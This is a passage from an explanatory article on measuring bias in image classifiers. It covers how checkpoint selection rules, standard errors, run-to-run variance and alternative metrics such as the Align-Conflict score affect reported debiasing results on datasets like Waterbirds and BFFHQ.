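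Conflicting accuracy and mean accuracy can rank methods differently when a method loses aligned accuracy. Seo and colleagues criticise earlier studies for reporting only conflicting accuracy on some datasets, including BFFHQ and Dogs & Cats, a collection of pet photographs in which fur brightness correlates with species. On Dogs & Cats, SelecMix had the highest conflicting accuracy in their comparison, 80.98%, but its aligned accuracy was 29.03%. BiasEdit had a conflicting accuracy of 69.04% and an aligned accuracy of 94.37%. SelecMix was therefore almost 12 points ahead on conflicting accuracy, but its mean accuracy was 55.00%, compared with 81.71% for BiasEdit.

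With two classes, a network that always predicts the opposite of the class the bias attribute indicates has a conflicting accuracy of 100%. In Colored MNIST, which has ten classes, the colour of a conflicting digit rules out only one digit, so a network using the same strategy would have to guess among the other nine and would be right about 11% of the time.

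## Checkpoint choice and sampling error

During training, developers save copies of a network, called checkpoints, often after every pass through the training data (an epoch). A run of 100 epochs can therefore produce 100 checkpoints, but a study usually reports results for only one. Accuracy on bias-conflicting samples can vary widely between checkpoints, so the rule for choosing one can change the accuracy gap more than the debiasing method does.

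Seo and colleagues scored the same methods under two rules. The validation rule picks the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on images held back at random from the training set. The test-set rule, which produced the Waterbirds results in the previous section, picks the one with the highest accuracy on the conflicting test images. Seo and colleagues say earlier studies did the same. For Waterbirds, with no conflicting images in training, the results were:

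| Method | Gap, validation rule | Gap, test-set rule | Mean, validation rule | Mean, test-set rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 73.35 | 59.49 | 58.42 | 63.92 |
| LfF | 43.56 | −7.94 | 61.69 | 67.61 |
| SelecMix | 29.56 | −55.77 | 69.44 | 55.83 |
| BiasEdit | 33.21 | 14.04 | 74.88 | 76.05 |

Under the validation rule, SelecMix had an aligned accuracy of 84.22% instead of 27.94%, and a conflicting accuracy of 54.66% instead of 83.71%. The gap changed by 85 points, and SelecMix fell from second place to last among the nine methods by mean accuracy.

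The test-set rule is improper because a test set should measure how well a finished network performs on images that played no part in making it. When researchers report the best test score among many checkpoints, part of that score is luck. Suppose 100 checkpoints all have a true conflicting accuracy of 50%, and the test set has 1,000 conflicting images. Chance typically moves each measured accuracy by 1.6 points, and the best of 100 independent results would be about 4 points too high. Real checkpoints are tested on the same images and make many of the same errors, so the overestimate is usually smaller.

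A change of 85 points is too large to be due to chance, though. The test-set rule ignores accuracy on aligned images, so it favours checkpoints with higher conflicting accuracy even when their aligned accuracy is lower. It also requires bias labels for the test set, which a developer facing an unknown bias would not have.

The validation rule does not use the test set, but it is a poor guide to bias. If the training set has no bias-conflicting images, a validation set taken from it has none either, so the rule maximises accuracy on bias-aligned images only. Seo and colleagues accept that a less biased validation set would be better, and suggest building one with their edited images.

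Lee and colleagues reviewed four earlier debiasing papers and found that three, including the one that introduced LfF, did not specify how they chose settings and checkpoints. The fourth used a validation set with equal numbers of aligned and conflicting samples. Building such a set requires bias labels for the training data and takes scarce conflicting samples away from training.

*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* compares selecting checkpoints by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and worst-class accuracy. Worst-class accuracy needs no bias labels, but if 95% of each class is aligned, each class's accuracy mostly reflects aligned samples, as the overall average does. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that the methods in its comparison that train without bias labels still use them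 to select the final model.

Delzer and Bender describe an alternative called feedback accuracy. A program edits images just enough to change the network's prediction, and a teacher, either a human expert or an unbiased network, judges whether each edited image belongs to the new class. Feedback accuracy is the share of edited images that do. If changing the background changes the prediction from "landbird" to "waterbird", the teacher will reject the edit and the score will fall. This method doesn't need bias labels, but it still requires expert work to judge the edited images.

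### The Align-Conflict score

Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean 2AC/(A + C) to choose both training settings and checkpoints. They compute it on the validation set and call it the Align-Conflict (AC) score.

Suppose a validation set has 950 aligned and 50 conflicting images. One checkpoint scores 99% on the aligned images and 40% on the conflicting ones, and a later checkpoint scores 95% and 70%. The earlier checkpoint has the higher average accuracy, at 96.1% compared with 93.8%. The later one has the higher AC score, at 2 × 95 × 70 / 165 = 80.6 compared with 2 × 99 × 40 / 139 = 57.0.

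Lee and colleagues compared selection by average validation accuracy with selection by AC score, averaging the test results of nine methods. On Waterbirds with a conflicting share of 0.5%, selecting by AC score raised conflicting accuracy from 33.31% to 52.13% and mean accuracy from 60.77% to 66.40%. These figures imply that aligned accuracy fell from 88.2% to 80.7% and that the gap shrank from 54.9 to 28.5 points. The training methods were the same in both cases, so the selection rule alone caused these changes.

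The benefit varied by dataset. On BFFHQ with the same conflicting share, conflicting accuracy rose only from 51.12% to 51.30%, and mean accuracy fell by 0.1 points. With a conflicting share of 5%, conflicting accuracy rose by about 3 points.

This requires someone to label the bias attribute for the whole validation set. Lee and colleagues note that this is much less work than labelling the training set, but it still departs from the assumption, common to many debiasing methods, that no such labels are available. The validation set also contains few conflicting samples when the bias is strong. With a 0.5% share of conflicting samples, the Waterbirds validation set had 1,193 aligned and 6 conflicting images, and the BFFHQ set had 1,990 and 10.

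With six conflicting images, one more correct answer raises C by 16.7 points. If A is 90%, going from three correct to four raises the AC score from 64.3 to 76.6. Judging by the Waterbirds result, six images helped on average, but they are too few to choose reliably between two similar checkpoints. Delzer and Bender also found in their experiments that model selection was unreliable because rare groups were scarce in the validation data. If the validation set has no conflicting images, the AC score is undefined.

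### The standard error of the gap

Even with a fixed checkpoint, the gap depends on which images happen to be in the test set. Treat the aligned test images as a random sample of N_A from a large population. If the network's true accuracy on that population is A, the measured accuracy has a variance of A(1 − A)/N_A. The same holds for the conflicting images. The two subsets contain different images, so their errors are independent and the variances add:

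SE(G) = √[A(1 − A)/N_A + C(1 − C)/N_C].

The standard error, SE, is the typical size of the difference between the measured and the true value. The mean accuracy is half the sum of A and C, so its variance is a quarter of the same total:

SE(M) = ½ √[A(1 − A)/N_A + C(1 − C)/N_C] = ½ SE(G).

The gap's standard error is therefore always twice that of the mean. A chance error of one point in A moves the gap by one point but the mean by half a point.

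For example, take 500 images in each subset, with A = 98% and C = 93%. Then

SE(G) = √(0.98 × 0.02/500 + 0.93 × 0.07/500) = 0.0130,

or 1.3 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, about 2.5 points. The measured gap of 5 points is thus compatible with a true gap anywhere from about 2.5 to 7.5. For the mean of 95.5%, the margin is about 1.3 points. To get the gap's margin down to one point, the test set would need about 3,250 images in each subset.

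### Is 4.46 smaller than 5.10?

On BFFHQ with a conflicting share of 20%, the gap is 5.10 points for the vanilla network and 4.46 for LfF. With 1,000 aligned and 1,000 conflicting test faces, the same formula gives a standard error of 0.92 points for the vanilla network and 1.65 for LfF, which is larger because LfF's accuracies are lower.

If the two networks had been evaluated on separate test sets, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.92² + 1.65²) = 1.89 points, giving a 95% margin of error of ±3.7 points. The observed difference of 0.64 points is well within that margin.

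Both networks classified the same faces, and a face that is hard for one is probably hard for the other, which makes the comparison more precise. If exactly one of the two networks is right on a share s of the N images in a subset, and their accuracies differ by d, the variance of the difference is (s − d²)/N. LfF was right on about 122 fewer aligned faces and 116 fewer conflicting ones than the vanilla network. The variance is lowest if LfF missed every face that the vanilla network missed, so that s equals d. Even then, the margin of error for a single pair of such networks would be 2.8 points.

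These calculations treat each network as fixed. The published accuracies are averages over five training runs, so they also vary because of differences between runs, though averaging reduces some of that variation.

### Variation between training runs

Two runs of the same method on the same data produce different networks, because training starts from random parameters and processes the images in random order. A number called the random seed determines both. For the BFFHQ experiment, Lee and colleagues report these standard deviations over five runs:

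| Method | Unbiased accuracy | Conflicting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 95.47 ± 0.40 | 92.92 ± 0.83 |
| LfF | 83.59 ± 3.82 | 81.36 ± 3.16 |

The reported results do not include a standard deviation for the gap, and it can't be calculated from these figures. On BFFHQ the gap is 2(U − C), so its standard deviation depends on how U and C vary together. It lies between twice the difference and twice the sum of their standard deviations, which is 1.3 to 14 points for LfF and 0.9 to 2.5 points for the vanilla network. Even with the lowest values, the standard error of the difference between the two five-run averages is 0.7 points if the runs are independent, which is more than the observed difference of 0.64 points. These results give no reason to believe that LfF reduced the gap.

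On Waterbirds with a conflicting share of 0.5%, the vanilla network's conflicting accuracy was 37.18 ± 16.71%. The test set has 4,327 images of each kind, so by the formula for one network, the 54-point gap has a standard error of only 0.85 points. But the gap's standard deviation between runs must have been at least 22 points. With a large test set, one network's gap can be measured precisely and still be a poor guide to the next run's. The study's largest spread was for DisEnt on Waterbirds at a conflicting share of 2%, where conflicting accuracy was 37.89 ± 32.20%.

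Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, looked for the cause of such variation. They trained small networks to predict income, with gender as the group attribute, and measured a version of the average odds difference that uses absolute values. They changed only the starting parameters in one set of 50 runs and only the order of the training data in another. Changing the data order produced nearly all the variation.

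The average odds difference also changed greatly between epochs within a single run, while a measure of overall performance stayed fairly steady. Across runs with the same data order, the average odds difference rose and fell together, with an average correlation of about 0.94. Ganesh and colleagues attribute this to under-represented groups, whose predictions are less certain and easily changed by the most recent training examples.

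This makes choosing a checkpoint harder, since a small gap may be due to the last few batches of training data. Ganesh and colleagues also show that a deliberately chosen data order can narrow the difference within one epoch, and that an adversary could use the same method to widen it. They suggest using the variation across epochs of one run to estimate the variation across runs, which takes less computation than training many times. Most of their experiments used networks with one hidden layer of 64 units, after accuracy had settled, so this estimate needs checking before anyone relies on it for large image networks.

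*An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) found a similar effect in face images. Changing the random seed affected accuracy on Asian faces, the minority group, more than changing any of the training settings tested. However, Lee and colleagues found that the learning rate strongly influenced debiasing results.

When a method modifies a trained network, the results before and after are not independent. Plumb and colleagues therefore report the standard deviation of the change. In the runway experiment, average precision on the balanced mix rose by 34.3 points, with a standard deviation of 7.3 over sixteen trials. The standard error of the average rise is 7.3/√16, or 1.8 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Plumb and colleagues give no standard deviations for the changes in the gaps.

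Some papers still report results from a single run. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports that its method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, and lists the use of one seed and one dataset as limitations. The 23.5-point rise is promising, but further runs are needed to tell how much of it would recur.

### Very small subsets

Plumb and colleagues wanted at least 30 test images for every combination of object and context, and searched the web for more where a combination had fewer. Thirty is enough to detect only large gaps. If they had measured the 45.4-point recall gap for tennis rackets on 30 images with people and 30 without, the margin of error would have been about 21 points. They could still have distinguished that gap from zero, but not a gap of 10 points.

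The standard-error formula also fails when a small subset has no errors. If a network gets 30 of 30 images right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true accuracy were known to be 100%. The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this by including every true accuracy at which the observed result would be reasonably probable. For 30 out of 30, the lower limit p of the 95% interval satisfies p³⁰ = 0.025, which gives 88.4%. For 10 out of 10, the lower limit is 69.2%.

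In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) use this interval for the share of bias-aligned pictures that an image generator produces. They also found that changing how the pictures are generated can change that share, even with the same trained model. When they asked Stable Diffusion for portraits of a lawyer, the share showing men varied from 94.9% to 98.7% depending on the number of steps used to generate each picture. Each percentage is based on at least 673 pictures, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

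### Sample size as a measure of bias

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, turn the calculation around. They propose measuring bias by how many samples a statistical test would need to detect it. The fewer it needs, the more biased the classifier. For error rates ε₁ and ε₂ in two groups, the approximate number per group is

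N = ½ [(z_α + z_β) / (arcsin √ε₁ − arcsin √ε₂)]².

The constants z_α and z_β depend on how often the test may give a false positive and how often it should detect a real difference. Changing them multiplies every N by the same factor, so the ranking of classifiers stays the same.

A difference of 10 points gives very different values of N, depending on the error rates:

| Error rates | Difference | N |
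|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 10 points | 319 |
| 10% and 20% | 10 points | 213 |
| 0% and 10% | 10 points | 42 |

The measure thus rates the same difference as a stronger bias when the classifier is more accurate, which can reverse a ranking. In one comparison of face recognition systems on white women and men, the first system had accuracies of 95.78% and 98.78%, a slightly smaller difference than the second system's 92.67% and 95.78%. But the new measure ranks the first system as more biased, because its N was 462 and the second system's was 946.

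For aligned and conflicting faces in BFFHQ, the formula gives N as about 260 for the vanilla network and 1,180 for LfF, although their gaps are nearly equal. The two-class model shows a difference in the same direction. In that model, when LfF failed to recognise age, it followed gender much less often than the vanilla network did.

The formula for N treats the measured error rates as exact, so N does not replace a standard error. LfF's gap of 4.46 points has a margin of about 3.2 points for a single network, and N ranges from roughly 400 to 16,000 within that margin. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues acknowledge that a different statistical test could give a different ranking. They also ignore the direction of the difference, so an over-corrected network could get the same N as one that follows the bias.

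### What a results table must show

Published tables often omit information that readers need. For example, *Learning Decomposable and Debiased Representations via Attribute-Centric Information Bottlenecks* (2024) reports only bias-conflicting accuracy for BFFHQ, so readers cannot calculate the gap or the mean.

The size of the test set can be unclear too. *BiaSwap*, which introduced BFFHQ, describes an evaluation set of 2,000 faces, while *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* gives 1,000 test images. Halving the number of both bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images makes the standard error of the gap 41% larger.

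The tables of Lee and colleagues contain enough to recover the gap, but not its standard deviation or worst-group accuracy. The main results of Seo and colleagues give both accuracies under both selection rules, averaged over three runs, but no standard deviations. A complete report would include the following:

| What to report | What a reader can then work out |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and number of test images for every combination of target and bias attribute | A, C, the signed gap, mean, unbiased and worst-group accuracy, the AC score, accuracy on other mixes, and standard errors |
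| All of these accuracies for each run separately | The standard deviation of any score, including the gap |
| The rule for choosing checkpoints and settings, with the data and bias labels it used | Whether the test set influenced the choice, and whether the method really works without bias labels |
| Conflicting share, architecture and pretraining | Which other published gaps are comparable |

With ten classes, the full set of combinations has a hundred entries and may have to go in an appendix. The main table can then give A and C with the number of images used to calculate each. To compare two methods on the same images as precisely as the data allow, a reader also needs each network's prediction for every test image, which researchers can publish in a separate file.
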